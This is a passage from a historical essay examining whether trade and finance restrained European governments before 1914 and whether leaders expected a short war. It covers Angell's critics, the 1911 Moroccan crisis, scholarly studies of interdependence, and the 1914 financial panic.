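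The point about battleships rebuts people who blamed war on sudden passion, but a government can also arm for years because it is afraid. The London *Times* hinted at this when it granted that the victor suffers too, and asked whether the vanquished did not suffer more. Angell thought it absurd that Germany would start a war it knew to be useless merely to make somebody else suffer more. He held that every defender's fear assumed an attacker who hoped to gain something, so the fear would disappear if the hope did. But the fear would disappear only if each side knew that the other had lost that hope. His belief that ideas no longer divided nations also overlooked nationalism, which followed existing frontiers or demanded new ones.

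Soldiers continued to dispute Angell's thesis until the last weeks of peace. In *The Fallacies of 'The Great Illusion'*, Barrow (1914) questioned the view that military power had become futile. The article is dated 1 July 1914, three days after the Austrian archduke was murdered at Sarajevo.

### The case for defending territory

Angell claimed that wealth in annexed territory stays with its owners. Ceadel objects that a country would then lose nothing by giving up territory, a conclusion Angell did not want. If the people of Kent would keep their farms and shops under German rule, Britain was wasting its money on the fleet that protected them. Ceadel called the claim implausible as well as inconsistent in *The founding text of International Relations?*, and notes that Angell later sometimes admitted its pacifist implications.

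Jones had noticed the same difficulty in 1915. Angell argued that a nation's prosperity did not depend on its power to defend itself, but he also supported British naval spending, and Jones could not reconcile the two positions.

Angell answered such critics by saying that he wanted the Germans to ask "Why should we go?", not for the English to say that the Germans might as well come. He told of a bank in a western American mining town that robbers used to attack because it held gold for the miners' wages. The attacks stopped after the company began to pay its men by cheque. Letting everyone know that the gold was gone protected the bank as well as guns could have. Angell held that Britain had to stay armed until the Germans knew that there was nothing to take.

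This explains why Britain might face an attack, but not what it would lose by giving in. Angell had to look beyond income to explain that loss. He wrote that he much preferred English law and social habits to German ones, and that nations had a right to protect even their follies against force. He could therefore consistently tell the British to defend themselves. But in making this argument he accepted Mahan's view that people will fight for things that bring them no profit, and a government that wanted to rule its neighbours might also fight for no profit.

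## Whether trade and finance restrained governments before 1914

Angell could have been wrong that conquest was unprofitable and still right that trade helped keep the peace. A government that expected some profit from victory might still have held back because war would cost it more in lost customers and credit. From 1871 to 1913 the great powers went through repeated crises without fighting each other. Historians and political scientists still disagree about how much economic interdependence contributed to that peace.

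### How economic ties could restrain or endanger

War cuts a country off from its enemy's customers and suppliers. In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) doubt that this loss of trade, though the most obvious restraint, can do much by itself. They first ask why states fight at all. Suppose two states quarrel over $100, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and fighting costs each $20. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than $30. They will fight only if they cannot agree on one, for instance because neither knows how much a war would hurt the other and both have a reason to bluff.

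Trade adds to the cost of war, but an opponent who knows this can demand more. The effect depends on who would lose the trade. In the table, which extends the same example, state A makes a single final offer to state B. A knows only that fighting would cost B any lost trade plus an amount between $0 and $40, with every amount equally likely.

| Trade lost in a war | A's best offer to B | Chance of war |
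|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | 25% |
| $10 by B only | $35 | 12.5% |
| $10 by each | $40 | 0% |

If B alone would lose trade in a war, A takes advantage by offering less. The risk of war would have disappeared if A had kept its offer at $40, so the lower offer undoes half of the benefit. The prospect of losing trade still makes war less likely here, which suggests that Gartzke and colleagues were too sceptical of it, but it reduces the risk much more when both sides would suffer.

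They put more faith in financial markets, which let a government show how determined it is without fighting. A minister who threatens war frightens investors, so share prices fall and borrowing becomes more expensive. A government that is bluffing will probably stop. If it carries on despite the losses, its opponent learns that the threat is serious and can then make a better offer. Economists call such an action a costly signal.

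Economic ties could also restrain governments through domestic lobbies. Exporters, shipowners and bankers may press ministers for peace, as Cobden and Mill expected, but landowners and manufacturers who want protection from foreign competition may lobby against them.

Economic ties can also make war more likely. A country that depends on foreign ore or grain may fear being cut off and decide to fight while it still can. Its suppliers and lenders can also exploit its dependence to extract concessions, a practice political scientists now call weaponised interdependence. The dependent country may give in but also build up its army so that it does not have to give in again, as Germany did after the Moroccan crisis of 1911.

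### Morocco and the Berlin panic of 1911

France had been extending its control over Morocco for years, against German objections. In February 1909 the two governments agreed to cooperate economically there, but the agreement had hardly any real consequences, according to 1914-1918 Online's *Moroccan Crises 1905-1911* (2014). In April and May 1911 French troops marched to Fez to rescue the sultan from a tribal revolt. The German government expected them to stay, and on 1 July it sent the gunboat *Panther* to the port of Agadir.

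Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, the German foreign secretary, wanted compensation for letting France have Morocco. In mid-July he asked for all of the French Congo. On 21 July David Lloyd George, the British chancellor of the exchequer, made a speech that was widely taken as a warning to Germany. Kiderlen reduced his demands in early August, but the talks stalled at the end of the month.

Investors then became frightened. On 9 September Berlin had its worst day of the crisis. People besieged newspaper offices to ask whether the army had mobilised, and savers withdrew their money from banks in Cologne, Essen and other towns. Foreigners were also calling in short-term loans. *Money Withdrawn from Berlin* (1911), a report in New Zealand's Evening Post of a dispatch from Paris, said that the Russian government was withdrawing the proceeds of its last loan and that French and British lenders were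 doing the same. It added that French financiers thought they could best prevent a conflict "through the pocket".

Paris was much calmer. In a letter of 15 September, *Morocco Crisis*, whose headline contrasted the two capitals, a London correspondent found it difficult to believe that Morocco would cause a European war. By then people believed Germany wanted only a strip of the Congo and economic privileges in Morocco. According to the Waikato Times' *Morocco* (1911), customers were still storming the Berlin banks with orders to sell on 21 September. But it also reported that both armies were sending home conscripts who had finished their service, so neither government was behaving as if it expected to fight.

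The two governments reached an agreement on 4 November. Germany accepted French control of Morocco and received about 100,000 square miles of the French Congo, much of it swamp and forest. Many Germans saw the agreement as a humiliation.

Engelsberg Ideas says that the flight of French capital forced Berlin to back down. Mulligan and Levy (2019), in *Rethinking Power Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914*, say more cautiously that French and Russian withdrawals contributed to the panic, that investors already worried by an economic downturn were prudent to leave, and that Kiderlen softened his position soon afterwards. The historian L. C. F. Turner listed the withdrawal of French loans as one of three reasons for the retreat. The others were that the German navy was weak against France and Britain together, and that Austria-Hungary and Russia were not interested in Morocco, which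 left the three western powers free to settle the matter.

Kiderlen gave up his largest demand a month before the panic, and the Kaiser did not want a war over Morocco, so the panic cannot explain why Germany avoided war. But it probably helped determine how quickly Germany settled and for how little. It also hit Germany much harder than France, which gave France an advantage in the bargaining.

Germany responded by trying to make itself less vulnerable. Army laws added about 29,000 men to its peacetime strength in 1912 and more than 130,000 in 1913. In 1913 parliament also agreed to double the gold in the state's war chest at Spandau, to 240 million marks. France extended military service from two years to three, and Russia planned to add nearly half a million men. Morocco was only one reason for these measures. Germany's 1913 army law owed more to the Balkan War of 1912, in which states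 friendly to Russia had driven Turkey out of most of its European territory. If financial pressure did restrain Germany in 1911, it also gave Germany a reason to prepare for another crisis.

### Peaceful crises in the west, wars in the east

Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu compared Europe's crises over four decades, since a single crisis cannot show how often economic pressure worked. In *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), they argue that economic interdependence did not fail in 1914, because the war began in a part of Europe that had little of it.

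Gartzke and Lupu divided the continent into two groups. Britain, France, Germany and their smaller neighbours traded heavily with one another, and Russia was attached to this group through its western trade and loans. The Balkan states, the Ottoman Empire, Austria-Hungary and Russia traded much less among themselves. Gartzke and Lupu measured a country's dependence on a partner as that partner's share of its foreign trade. An early version, *Economic Interdependence and the First World War* (Gartzke and Lupu 2011), gives the figures for 1913. On average, each western power and Russia did about 10 per cent of its trade with each of the others, compared with 5 per cent in the eastern group.

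| Countries | First country's dependence on the second | Second country's dependence on the first | August 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 13.5% | 45.5% | enemies |
| Britain and Germany | 10.0% | 11.8% | enemies |
| France and Germany | 11.7% | 7.0% | enemies |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 9.3% | 37.0% | allies |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4.2% | 3.5% | enemies |

In the western group, disputes ended without war. In 1893 Britain persuaded Siam, which depended on British support, to give up territory to France. In 1898 French troops withdrew from Fashoda on the Nile after a long standoff with the British. In 1904 the Russian fleet, on its way to fight Japan, fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, and Britain did not retaliate although it was Japan's ally. Germany backed down over Morocco in 1906 and 1911. In the eastern group, Serbia and Montenegro fought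 Turkey in 1876, and Russia joined the fighting the next year. Serbia fought Bulgaria in 1885, Greece fought Turkey in 1897, and the Balkan states fought two wars in 1912 and 1913.

Factors other than trade could also explain this contrast. The western disputes were mostly about distant colonies, which a government could give up without endangering itself, while the eastern ones were about neighboring land and put the survival of the Ottoman Empire and Austria-Hungary in question. A war between Britain and France would also have been far more dangerous to both sides than one between Serbia and Bulgaria, regardless of how much they traded.

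Austria-Hungary and Russia are a particular problem for the theory. They traded very little with each other and clashed over the Balkans in 1908-09 and 1912-13, yet they did not fight until 1914. Gartzke and Lupu attribute this largely to concessions by Russia and Germany. Russia gave way in 1909 after Germany threatened war. In 1912 Germany declined to support Austria-Hungary's ambitions, and Russia then withdrew its support for Serbia's. But Russia had been weak since its defeat by Japan, and that alone could explain its caution in 1909.

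Mulligan and Levy object that the division between east and west is too sharp. Germany and Russia were among each other's most important trading partners, and the Balkan states borrowed in Paris and Berlin. Russia's placement matters a great deal because average dependence in the western group falls to about 8.5 per cent without the Russo-German pair. Germany and Russia also did more than any other pair to turn a Balkan war into a European one.

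Bad relations could also have kept trade low in the east. Serbia turned to France for imports and formed a customs union with Bulgaria, and in 1906 Austria-Hungary responded by stopping imports of Serbian livestock, in a dispute known as the Pig War. Serbia found other customers, and its trade with Austria-Hungary collapsed. By 1914 the two countries had little trade to lose, but politics had caused much of the fall. Some statistical studies of larger sets of countries found that conflict reduces trade but that trade does not reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, found that trade does make conflict less likely, even after allowing for the damage that conflict does to trade. Their result makes the theory more credible in general, but it cannot show what happened between Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

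Gartzke and Lupu also have to explain why the western powers joined a war that began in the east. They compare the crises to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so each tries to convince the other that he cannot swerve. Germany and Russia each expected the other to give way because war would be so expensive, and each tried to look unable to retreat by binding itself more tightly to its ally. In a shorter account, Gartzke and Lupu (2014) write that this in effect gave control of German and Russian foreign policy to countries with less to lose.

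If they are right, interdependence restrained the western powers but also tempted them to take risks, since each could count on the others' fear of losing trade. This fits Germany's behaviour in 1909 better than in 1914. In 1914 the German government promised Austria-Hungary its support at the start of the crisis, so Germany was not dragged in unwillingly. Germany also had a great deal to lose, since Russia, Britain and France together accounted for 32 per cent of its foreign trade, equal to about 12 per cent of its national income.

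### What one war can show

Critics of Angell usually treat 1914 as decisive evidence against him, because Europe was interdependent and still went to war. Gartzke and Lupu answer that one war cannot refute a claim about probability. Trade may make war less likely without making it impossible.

Suppose that trade halved the chance of a general war from 4 per cent a year to 2 per cent. The chance of at least one such war over 43 years would have fallen from 83 per cent to 58 per cent, so a war would still have been more likely than not.

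The long peace is also weak evidence for the theory. If the chance of war is 4 per cent a year, the chance of 43 years of peace followed by war in the next year is about 0.7 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it is about 0.8 per cent. Europe's actual record is almost equally likely at either rate, so it gives little reason to prefer one over the other. The outbreak of war does refute the claim that trade rules out war.

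Researchers therefore need many cases, including crises that ended peacefully and periods without a crisis. A study that looks only at the outbreak of wars will miss every war that trade prevented. Gartzke and Lupu add that successful restraint leaves few documents. Ministers who never considered a war had no reason to record that trade had deterred them, and those who backed down did not like to publicize the pressure on them. This is true, but the lack of documents makes their theory harder to test as well as to refute.

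### Tariffs, bond prices and wartime trade

In a 2007 article, Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney compared 32 countries from 1865 to 1914, using about 1,300 yearly observations. They looked at tariffs instead of the amount of trade because transport was becoming so cheap that trade could grow even while governments were trying to limit it. Countries with lower tariffs took part in fewer military disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars.

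They explain this through domestic politics. Tariffs give a government revenue and protect groups that may favour an aggressive foreign policy, while free trade strengthens exporters who want peace. Prussian landowners, for example, relied on subsidies to sell grain in western Russia and supported a hard line against Russia in the months before the war. Tariffs between Germany and Russia had also been rising.

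Gartzke and Lupu prefer to measure trade rather than tariffs, which they think are too closely tied to the forces that push states towards war. A nationalist government might raise tariffs and also pick quarrels, and a government that was arming might raise tariffs to pay for it. In both cases tariffs would accompany conflict without causing it. Britain, the only great power without significant tariffs, had fewer reasons than the others to fight over trade but still went to war in 1914. But Britain is only one of 32 countries, so its case does little to weaken the general pattern.

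Governments could take warning from financial markets only if investors noticed the danger. Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, used prices and commentaries from the financial press to measure how much political events moved bond prices in London, then the world's largest financial market. Such events had a much smaller effect from 1881 to 1914 than from 1843 to 1880. He considers several explanations, including the spread of the gold standard and better public finances, and prefers the growing separation of national bond markets. But he finds that even this cannot explain why investors in London were so slow to see the risk of war in 1914.

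His findings weaken the argument that governments could use markets to show determination. A threat that does not move prices does a government no financial harm, so it gives the other side no proof of resolve. The Berlin panic of 1911 shows that short-term loans and shares could still react violently. But investors had seen crisis after crisis end peacefully, and they reacted less to each new one just as the alliances were making crises more dangerous.

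Trade may also have restrained governments less than its size suggests, because countries could replace much of it. The main opponents in the First World War had been each other's largest trading partners. In *Commerce and Conflict*, Gowa and Hicks (2015) assembled new data on wartime trade and found that the belligerents turned to other suppliers and customers. This was less efficient, but the loss was small compared with the war's other costs. In a broader study, Feldman and Sadeh similarly found that war, on average, hardly affected a country's trade with states outside the conflict, because firms shifted their business to them.

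The opportunity cost of losing a trading partner is therefore only what a country loses by switching to the next best one. If a British mill can replace German dye worth £100 with American dye at £120, it loses £20. In 1914, however, nobody outside Germany made enough dye, and British textile firms ran short. Germany found it hardest to switch because the Royal Navy stood between it and most other suppliers. The cost of losing trade therefore differed between countries, and depended on sea power as much as on the amount of trade before the war.

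### How interdependence may have made war more likely

Some scholars think globalisation did more to cause the war than to delay it. The political scientist David Rowe argues that it weakened the great powers' ability to deter each other. Cheap transport raised demand for what each country had in abundance. In most of Europe that was labour, so wages rose and soldiers became more expensive to recruit and keep. Imports of American and Russian grain hurt the landowning families who supplied many of the officers. On Rowe's account, trade made it harder for states to raise armies, as liberals had hoped, but it also became harder to maintain the forces that deterred attack, and governments grew more anxious.

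Conscription is a difficulty for this argument because it let governments take men without paying them a market wage, and the armies grew very fast after 1911. Still, Rowe identifies a possibility that Cobden and Angell overlooked. Trade may create an opportunity for an attack if it weakens some armies more than others.

Dale Copeland, another political scientist, argues that leaders care more about the trade they expect than the trade they have. They will keep the peace if they expect trade to grow, but may fight even while it is booming if they expect others to shut them out. He tested this argument on 40 periods of tension or war among the great powers between 1790 and 1991 and found that it fitted about 87 per cent of those he counted. For 1914 he points to Germany, whose leaders had worried since the 1890s that Britain, France and Russia would close their empires to German goods.

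In a roundtable on Copeland's book (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues 2016), Benjamin Fordham calls the emphasis on expectations sensible but the test biased, because all the periods Copeland studied ended in a crisis or a war. Copeland left out long spells of good relations, such as those between Britain and the United States after 1896, in which growing trade may have helped keep the peace. Fordham also thinks the theory is a better version of the opportunity-cost argument, not an alternative to it, since a government that goes to war gives up future trade as well as present trade.

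Mulligan and Levy doubt that Copeland describes German opinion correctly. The fears he cites arose about twenty years before the war, and in 1913 and 1914 many German politicians and businessmen expected that continued peace and trade would strengthen their country. If they were right, Germany had good reason to wait.

In *The Fraying Bonds of Peace* (Mulligan 2026), William Mulligan tries to explain the peace as well as the war. He argues that economic ties made leaders very reluctant to use force against each other, so they competed for power through loans, railways, trade treaties and teams of foreign advisers instead. Britain and France, which had the most money to lend, did this most effectively. Germany's economy was large but easily shaken by a financial setback, and Italy, Austria-Hungary and Russia could not protect important interests by economic means at all.

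France used loans to compete for diplomatic and military advantage. It made a 1906 loan to Russia conditional on Russian support over Morocco, and in 1912 and 1913 it tied further loans to railways that would carry Russian troops to the German frontier. In the Balkans, borrowers often had to buy weapons from the lending country's factories. By 1914 Serbia and Greece were borrowing from France, while Bulgaria was about to borrow from Germany. Austria-Hungary had once dominated Serbia's trade, but after the Pig War it had little economic hold over Serbia and could not outbid France.

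According to Mulligan, the governments that were losing this contest turned to force between the autumn of 1911 and the spring of 1914. Italy invaded Ottoman Libya in September 1911. Germany and Russia enlarged their armies. In October 1913 Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum to withdraw its troops from Albania, and Serbia obeyed. None of these governments wanted a general war, but others responded in kind, and their combined actions produced one.

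In Mulligan's account, a French loan to Serbia made Austria-Hungary less secure even though it created no tie between France and Austria-Hungary. A simple comparison of trade figures cannot explain this effect. Levy and Mulligan developed the point in a later article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, which considered how interdependence affected all the powers together as well as pairs of trading partners.

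It is harder to say how much of the turn to force had economic causes. Austria-Hungary feared Serbia mainly because millions of South Slavs lived within its own borders, and it would have feared Serbia even without French loans. This account counts both Russia and Italy as losers, but French money paid for much of Russia's military recovery, and Italy stayed out of the war in August 1914, partly because it depended on British coal and could not defend its coasts against the British and French fleets. Economic weakness made Italy cautious toward Britain but not toward the Ottoman Empire. Mulligan is most convincing on Germany, where the financial panic, the humiliation over Morocco and the first new army law followed one another within nine months.

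### British plans for economic warfare

British officials had noticed how much Germany relied on Britain. British firms owned nearly half of the world's steamships and insured many of the rest, London banks financed much of German trade, and British companies ran most of the undersea telegraph cables. Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that the Admiralty wanted to deny Germany ships, insurance, credit and communications all at once, as soon as war broke out, and make its economy collapse within months. Lambert distinguishes this from a traditional blockade, which takes years to work.

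The plan used Angell's description of finance, but where he had expected the fear of ruined credit to restrain Germany, the planners hoped to ruin German credit themselves. This would also hurt Britain, because British banks would lose the money that German merchants owed them and British shipowners would lose customers. Engelsberg Ideas compares this to a dilemma that the United States now faces: a country at the centre of the world's financial system cannot use that system as a weapon without endangering the source of its own power.

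Several historians reject Lambert's claim that Britain adopted this as a strategy for a short war. Alan Kramer has criticised it, and Matthew Seligmann gives a different account of the navy's plans. Mulligan and Levy think Lambert's own research undermines his claim. In 1912 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet on strategy, concluded that financial pressure might succeed because it would be prolonged, but that a prolonged war would also damage the British economy. Lambert himself describes how the government began to apply the plan in August 1914 and gave up most of it within weeks, as British firms complained and the United States objected. Britain then fell back on the slower blockade.

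The critics are probably right about strategy. British ministers never had a weapon that they trusted to win a war in a few months. But the planning itself is not in doubt, and Germany also prepared for economic warfare. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff and nephew of the field marshal, accepted that a war might be long and that Britain would try to cut Germany off. He changed the plan for invading France so that his armies would not cross the Netherlands, which he wanted to keep neutral as a "windpipe" through which Germany could go on trading.

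### The financial panic of 1914

Many people had foreseen that a European war would cause a financial crisis. In *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, Ferguson (2005) quotes an 1885 editorial in *The Economist* that predicted heavy government borrowing, a rush for gold at the Bank of England and falling prices for European bonds. Bloch expected securities to lose 25 to 50 per cent of their value as soon as war began. On 22 July 1914 a Russian diplomat in Berlin warned a German colleague that German investors would pay for the methods of Austrian politicians.

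Investors in London reacted little to the murder of the Austrian archduke on 28 June. Panic began only after Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. Foreigners sold whatever they could, and stock exchanges closed one after another to stop prices from falling further. The London and New York exchanges both closed on 31 July. Because the exchanges were closed, nobody could tell whether Bloch's estimate was correct.

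Much of what Angell had described then happened, although German troops had not come near London. Merchants abroad could not send money to pay their bills, of which about £350 million worth were outstanding. This threatened to ruin the London firms that had guaranteed the bills and the banks that held them. The Bank of England's reserve fell from £29 million to £10 million in just over two weeks, and the Bank raised its interest rate from 3 per cent to 10 per cent between 30 July and 1 August.

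Bankers tried to stop the war. Walter Cunliffe, the governor of the Bank of England, told Lloyd George that the City of London was wholly opposed to intervention. The Rothschilds in London and Paris also pressed for peace. Britain declared war three days after the Bank raised its rate to 10 per cent. The lobby that Cobden and Mill had relied on had access to ministers, but ministers were weighing its losses against the danger of a German victory over France.

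Governments also could not tell from the 1914 panic whether their opponents were determined or bluffing. In 1911 investors had withdrawn money from Berlin while France and Germany still had weeks to bargain, and the pressure fell mainly on Germany. In 1914 markets everywhere collapsed within days, after Austria-Hungary had already committed itself.

Governments contained the crisis by suspending the rules on which Angell's argument depended. The British government kept the banks shut until 7 August, postponed the payment of most debts, and printed £1 and ten-shilling notes so that people would not need gold. On 12 August it promised to cover any losses the Bank of England made by buying the frozen bills. The Bank bought about £120 million of them, including bills that German and Austrian debtors could no longer pay. France also postponed debt payments, and Germany stopped exchanging its notes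 for gold and set up special offices to lend against goods and securities. The Bank of England's interest rate was back to 5 per cent by 8 August, and the London Stock Exchange reopened in January 1915.

Angell had assumed that a government would have to keep the peace or let its banks fail. In 1914 governments found that they could protect banks from many of the war's effects and make taxpayers and savers pay later.

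## What the leaders of 1914 expected a war to cost

Warnings of economic ruin reached people in power. On 23 July 1914, twelve days before Britain entered the war, Sir Edward Grey told the Austrian ambassador in London that if four great powers fought, the expense and the interruption of trade would bring a complete collapse of European credit and industry. He expected upheavals worse than the revolutions of 1848, whoever won. Most of his forecast resembled Bloch's.

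One explanation is that most leaders, unlike Grey, expected a short war and so did not believe the warnings. Another is that many expected a long and terrible war and chose it anyway. Better information might have kept the peace if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, Bloch and Angell could have told these leaders little they did not already know.

### The case for a short-war illusion

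In the 1970s and 1980s most historians thought that Europe's leaders had expected a quick victory. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, added that both soldiers and civilians had come to believe that attack was stronger than defence, although evidence from recent wars suggested the opposite. He considered this belief a principal cause of the war.

Political and military figures in France, Britain and Germany predicted that a war would be short or that attacking would win it. Émile Driant, a French deputy, said in 1912 that the first great battle would decide the whole war. The British general Richard Haking promised that the offensive would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens". In July 1914 the Bavarian envoy in Berlin reported that the German General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. Early in August the Kaiser told departing troops that they would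 be home before the leaves had fallen.

Ferdinand Foch, who taught at the French staff college, even argued that faster-firing weapons helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But Foch's calculation ignored how many of those bullets would hit. Suppose that one shot in fifty hits a man in the open, and that a man in a trench is an eighth as likely to be hit because only about an eighth of his height is exposed. At ten shots a minute, the attackers hit 50 of the 1,000 defenders (5 per cent) in the first minute, while the defenders hit 200 of the 2,000 attackers (10 per cent). At one shot a minute, the attackers would lose only 1 per cent of their men in that time, and most of them would reach the trench.

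Van Evera explained how such beliefs could lead to war. If attack is easy, a government gains more by expanding and has more to fear from neighbours that might do the same. Small differences in strength matter more, so mobilising or striking first brings a larger advantage. Governments then hide their preparations, hurry their diplomacy and bind themselves more tightly to allies, which helps local quarrels spread.

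In the last days of July 1914, generals spoke as if hours mattered. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned ministers that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. On 30 July the younger Moltke, his German counterpart, urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise because "every hour of delay" favoured Russia. Van Evera admits that there is little direct evidence of why governments mobilised when they did, and that he had to infer many of their reasons from what they believed and how secretly they acted.

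In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, also published in 1984, the political scientist Jack Snyder asked why professional soldiers held on to such a doctrine. He compared French, German and Russian war plans and attributed this partly to the armies' own interests. An attacking army can follow its own timetable, while a defender has to wait and improvise. Plans for a decisive attack also gave generals prestige and helped them keep ministers out of military business.

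Some of Van Evera's quotations are weak evidence of what anyone privately expected. The Kaiser was encouraging men who were about to fight, and was unlikely to tell them to prepare for four years of war. Driant wanted the idea of attack to "penetrate the spirit of our nation", so he was advocating as much as predicting. The phrase "over by Christmas" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The historian David Morgan-Owen, in 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* (2025), traces it to the pressure on British men to enlist, when people used it to criticise those who had not yet done so.

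A general could believe in attack without expecting a short war. Foch wrote that modern wars would absorb all the nation's resources. According to Morgan-Owen, Joffre attacked in August 1914 mainly to hold German troops in the west while Russia advanced in the east, and did not expect his first battles to decide the war. His warning about lost miles makes as much sense for a long war as for a short one, since France would have to fight on without the mines and factories in the lost territory.

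### Soldiers who expected a long war

The best-known warning of a long war came from the elder Moltke, the general who had beaten Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. On 14 May 1890 he told the German parliament that the great powers were now too well armed for one or two campaigns to defeat any of them. In the translation printed in the Waikato Times' *Von Moltke*, he said there could be "another Seven Years' War, or even a Thirty Years' War", and cried woe to whoever set Europe on fire. The Spectator's *Two Speeches in the Reichstag*, published three days later, called this by far the most appalling prediction yet made about the next war. The magazine thought he had destroyed many people's hope that wars between whole nations, however bloody, would at least be short.

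Moltke was speaking for a bill to enlarge the army, which gave him a reason to make the danger sound as great as possible. But he told parliament that even a victorious Germany might have to fight for years, when he could have frightened it by describing a sudden invasion. He concluded that Germany should arm more heavily, because only strength would preserve the peace a little longer.

His nephew, the younger Moltke, held similar views. In a letter to his wife, he wrote that he had told the Kaiser in January 1905, a year before he became chief of the General Staff, that the next war would be a long struggle against a whole people and would exhaust Germany even if it won. Oliver Stein, in 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), describes him as convinced that the war would be long even if the army carried out its plan for a quick victory over France. Moltke decided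 to spare the Netherlands to keep it as a trade route, which would have been pointless in a six-week war. He also tried to build up long-term supplies. Colmar von der Goltz and Wilhelm von Blume, two leading military writers, expected a long war as well.

The historian Stig Förster (1995) used such evidence in *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914* to challenge the belief that the German General Staff had suffered from a short-war illusion. The political scientist Keir Lieber (2007) went further in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, concluding that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open", knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. He noted that some of the officers who best understood how long a war might last were among the keenest to fight one.

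Lieber also drew on Terence Zuber, a former American officer, who claimed in 1999 that the German plan for a quick victory over France had never existed. Historians had always traced the plan to a memorandum that Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, wrote in December 1905. The memorandum called for divisions that Germany did not have, and Schlieffen kept it among his private papers. Zuber thought Schlieffen had written it to persuade the government to pay for a larger army. Many historians rejected Zuber's claim, as Stein reports, although the dispute brought new documents to light. The dispute does not settle what Moltke expected in 1914, when he sent seven of his eight armies west, because a general can order a rapid attack without being confident that it will work.

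In The Conversation's *Four things we get wrong about World War I*, the economic historian Mark Harrison argues that decision-makers in every country foresaw the war's scale, length and even outcome. He calls their attitude "rational pessimism", meaning that they feared their enemies but feared the future more.

### The chancellor and the British cabinet

Civilians decided on war in Germany, Britain and France, and their expectations are harder to establish. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, left contradictory evidence. In July 1914 his adviser Kurt Riezler wrote in his diary that Bethmann expected a war to overturn everything that existed, however it ended. In the entry for 14 July, Riezler wrote that Bethmann considered Germany's action a "leap in the dark" and his gravest duty. Some scholars distrust these entries, which survive on loose sheets that Riezler may have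 rewritten later.

Van Evera, however, quotes Bethmann as expecting a "brief storm". The phrase comes from the memoirs of Bernhard von Bülow, his predecessor as chancellor, who disliked him and had good reason to make him look foolish. Neither witness is reliable enough to settle the matter. But when Bethmann spoke of leaping in the dark, he was admitting that he did not know what would follow, and that uncertainty fits both quotations better than a firm forecast would.

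Bethmann may have been more wrong about who would fight than about how long the war would last. A government can expect a European war to be terrible and still underestimate how likely its own actions are to start one. For much of July, the German government hoped the war would stay between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. The essay *Kriegsursachen und Kriegsausbruch 1914* (2020) refers in this context to an illusion of limited war.

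In Britain, the clearest forecast of a long war came too late to affect the decision to fight. Earl Kitchener, the country's most famous soldier, joined the cabinet as war secretary on 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war. He told his colleagues that the war would last at least three years. Grey later recalled that most of them found this unlikely, if not incredible.

Yet the cabinet let Kitchener start raising an army that could not be ready until well into 1915, and hardly anyone objected. On 15 August Winston Churchill proposed orders for destroyers and submarines, some of which could not enter service before the middle of 1915, and wrote that the position would need reviewing "after the first six months of war". Morgan-Owen concludes that British leaders assumed the war would be long and thought a long war would probably suit Britain. The orders are better evidence of prudence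 than of expectation, since a minister may plan for a long war while still hoping for a short one. Ministers also gave them after Britain had joined the war, when they had good reason to prepare for the worst.

### Planning a short war for fear of a long one

The younger Moltke said that attack was the best defence, but he also expected a long war, which is why Van Evera and Lieber can both quote him. German generals thought that their enemies' larger populations and greater wealth would put Germany at a disadvantage in a long war. Stein writes that the generals disagreed about how long the next war would last but agreed on the need for a powerful offensive, because they all expected terrible destruction and wanted to end the war quickly.

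A simple calculation shows why a pessimist might plan this way. Suppose Germany has a 10 per cent chance of winning a long war. Suppose also that an immediate attack on France has a 40 per cent chance of bringing a quick victory, and that a long war follows if it fails. The attack raises Germany's overall chance of winning to 46 per cent, so it is a much better plan even though the general who orders it thinks it will probably fail.

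This explains the offensive plan but not the decision to go to war. A general who gave his country a 46 per cent chance of winning, with terrible losses, would have had good reason to advise peace. It also does not fully explain why Germany prepared so little for the long war that Moltke feared. The Prussian War Ministry blocked his plans for stockpiling. Its officials argued that modern economies were so sensitive that whichever side lost the first battles would stop fighting. Schlieffen had made a similar argument in a 1909 article, writing that long wars had become impossible because nations now depended on uninterrupted trade and industry.

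Bloch and Angell had hoped that the fragility of modern economies would make governments keep the peace, while Schlieffen and the War Ministry inferred from it that any war would be short. Some French and Russian planners thought a war would end within four months if Britain joined in and cut Germany off from overseas trade. People who reasoned this way took each new proof that Europe could not afford a long war as further evidence that it would not have to fight one.

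In Germany, the chief of the General Staff and several prominent writers expected a long war, while Schlieffen, his pupils and the War Ministry expected a short one. Lieber's "almost certainly" is therefore too strong for German leaders as a group, though it fits the younger Moltke well. Harrison also goes too far when he says that those who designed the war foresaw its length and outcome. If they had, Germany would hardly have started without a grain reserve, and the French army would not have been short of shells by September. But the evidence for a general short-war illusion is weaker still. Morgan-Owen finds no agreement on a short war among the military or political leaders of any country, and most of those who hoped for one knew that they might not get it.

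In *Failure of Imagination* (Farrugia 2013), Peter Farrugia blames the public and the elites for not listening to Bloch and Angell, and argues that they could not picture what a war would do. As an example of recklessness, he quotes Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, who said at the start of the war, "Even if we are ruined by it, it was still beautiful." But Falkenhayn had clearly thought of ruin, so his remark is better evidence that he did not mind the prospect enough.

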